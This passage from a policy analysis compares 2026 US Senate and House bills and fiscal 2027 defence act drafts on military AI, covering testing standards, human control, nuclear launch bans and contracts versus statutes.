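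The first assessments are due about two years after the act became law. If a lab releases a model every three months, and the Pentagon meets Hegseth's target of fielding each one within 30 days, about eight of the lab's models could enter service before the deadline.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the benefits of better security. Because Hegseth's January strategy put speed first, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress will have to be "dogged" in checking that the Pentagon does this rigorously.

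Congress has more influence over autonomous weapons than the table suggests. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. So the defence committees should learn if the Pentagon loosens the directive, even if the public does not.

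### The 2026 bills

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them.

| Bill | Senators | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life (section 2(a)) |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence (section 6(c)(1)) |
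| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators (section 2(c)(3)(C)(vii)) |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs (section 4(c)(5)) |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design, testing and training that help operators understand a weapon (section 2(3)) |
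| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills of the people who use it (section 2(c)) |

Slotkin's standard of readiness is the clearest in the table, and an early version of Maven would have failed it. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven's software identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those tests involved older image-recognition software, but language models could be compared with human analysts in the same way.

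An error rate does not measure the total number of errors, however. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what it could have processed before Maven. A model with the same error rate as human analysts would pass Slotkin's test and still produce ten times as many wrong targets at that pace. The larger number of correct targets might justify this, but the bill's standard would not be a way to judge whether it does.

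Nearly every bill also requires some form of human control, but according to Just Security, none fully defines it. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. At that rate, twenty officers working in parallel around the clock could spend almost an hour on each target, while two would have less than six minutes. A law that requires "human judgment" but not a minimum review time or an independent source of information would permit both arrangements.

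Just Security sorts the safeguards in the bills into five categories: human control, operator competence, testing, monitoring and outright bans. None covers retaliation against a supplier that asks for limits, which is the central issue in Anthropic's lawsuits.

### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the Coons–Reed bill into its draft of the next defence act, which it finished on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted the text, along with much of Kelly's bill on human responsibility. The committee formally reported the draft, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), five days later.

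According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target. Failures and near misses would go into a central repository, which could supply evidence from real use. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

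The independent test office would have to confirm that each system works against an adversary who adapts to it. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after staff cuts that had already reduced its oversight. Congress can require the testing, but without people to do it, the office may do little more than sign test plans.

On nuclear weapons, the Senate draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Biden's framework also covered the actions that inform the president's decision. If a model summarising radar warnings wrongly reported an incoming attack, a human could make the launch decision based on that report without violating the Senate's ban. Gillibrand's bill would go further by banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

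The committee's draft is firmest against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which no official openly wants. But its protections against domestic surveillance, where existing law leaves a known gap, are less specific than those in several of the Democratic bills.

The House took a lighter approach to autonomous weapons. Its armed services committee approved a bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. An early draft from the committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (section 1501), a framework for deploying models rapidly (section 1512) and an update of the policy on autonomous systems (section 1513). The committee's bill gives the Pentagon a year to make that update and requires procedures that identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation,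 an advocacy group, criticised the bill for lacking clear standards on how to test and deploy advanced AI.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate's version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to put robust limits into the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

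A combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December. It would authorise $1.15 trillion, according to Carter's *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026). Some sections concern testing, such as section 212 on deputy directors for the independent test office and section 217 on a repository of test data. Section 234 would start a pilot programme on protecting the data in AI systems.

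On that date the bill was still awaiting votes. The wording described above on autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and surveillance comes from the June drafts. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from both drafts.

### Civilian contracts and the White House Accord

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote its own contract language on lawful use for civilian purchases. The Pentagon negotiates separately with the labs for its classified networks, so the GSA language would mainly affect it when it orders through GSA contracts. Even then, the language would not limit military AI beyond existing law because, like the Pentagon's own clause, it allows lawful use.

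The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

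These commitments concern how the companies run themselves, not what customers do with their models. An auditor could check whether a lab tests its models properly before release, and the Pentagon could use those results as part of a safety case. But if a lab cannot see into a classified network, its auditor presumably could not either.

### Contract or statute

One objection to governing military AI by contract is that voters can't read the full terms. The public knows OpenAI's terms only from excerpts the company chose to publish, and Google's only from an unnamed source. Another objection is that the terms are easy to change. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their surveillance terms within days of making their deal. That amendment strengthened the limits, but the two parties could weaken them just as privately.

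Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, so if one lab refuses some work, the Pentagon can take it to another supplier. A statute would cover every supplier's models and any the Pentagon runs itself. It would also protect a cautious lab from losing business to a less cautious one, because neither could offer its models for the forbidden use.

Enforcement would improve too, though less than it first appears. Congressional committees and inspectors general can demand classified records, which a supplier usually cannot. But someone has to ask for them, and a person harmed by a secret programme may never find out. Horowitz raises a harder problem, the growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. If that concern is justified, courts and committees would still have a law to rely on, but they would have to act to enforce it.

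Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues in the same piece that Congress should set the limits on surveillance, rather than a lab or the executive acting alone. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of Trump's memorandum into law, including the updated rules on autonomous weapons once the Pentagon issues them. That would make the rules more stable, but Congress would first need to check that the updated weapons rules were worth preserving.

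The main objection to statutes is that models change faster than laws. Suppose Congress banned language models from matching vehicle reports because they got 5 per cent of cases wrong. Two years later, a new model might get only 0.5 per cent wrong, compared with 2 per cent for human analysts. Until Congress repealed the ban, the Pentagon would have to use the less accurate human analysts. A statute could also be too permissive, if Congress approved a use because of one model's results and the next model had a new fault.

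This objection is strong against a law that names a model or fixes a number. It is weaker against Slotkin's approach, which compares each system with trained people and so adjusts as models improve. It has very little force against a ban on mass surveillance, because the reason for that ban does not depend on the model's accuracy.

Congress can also correct its mistakes every year in the defence act. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause under which detailed rules on autonomous weapons would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. That would stop outdated rules from lasting indefinitely, but a useful limit could also lapse if negotiators failed to agree on renewing it. A safer version might apply the expiry date to technical requirements and leave bans on particular purposes in force until Congress votes to lift them.
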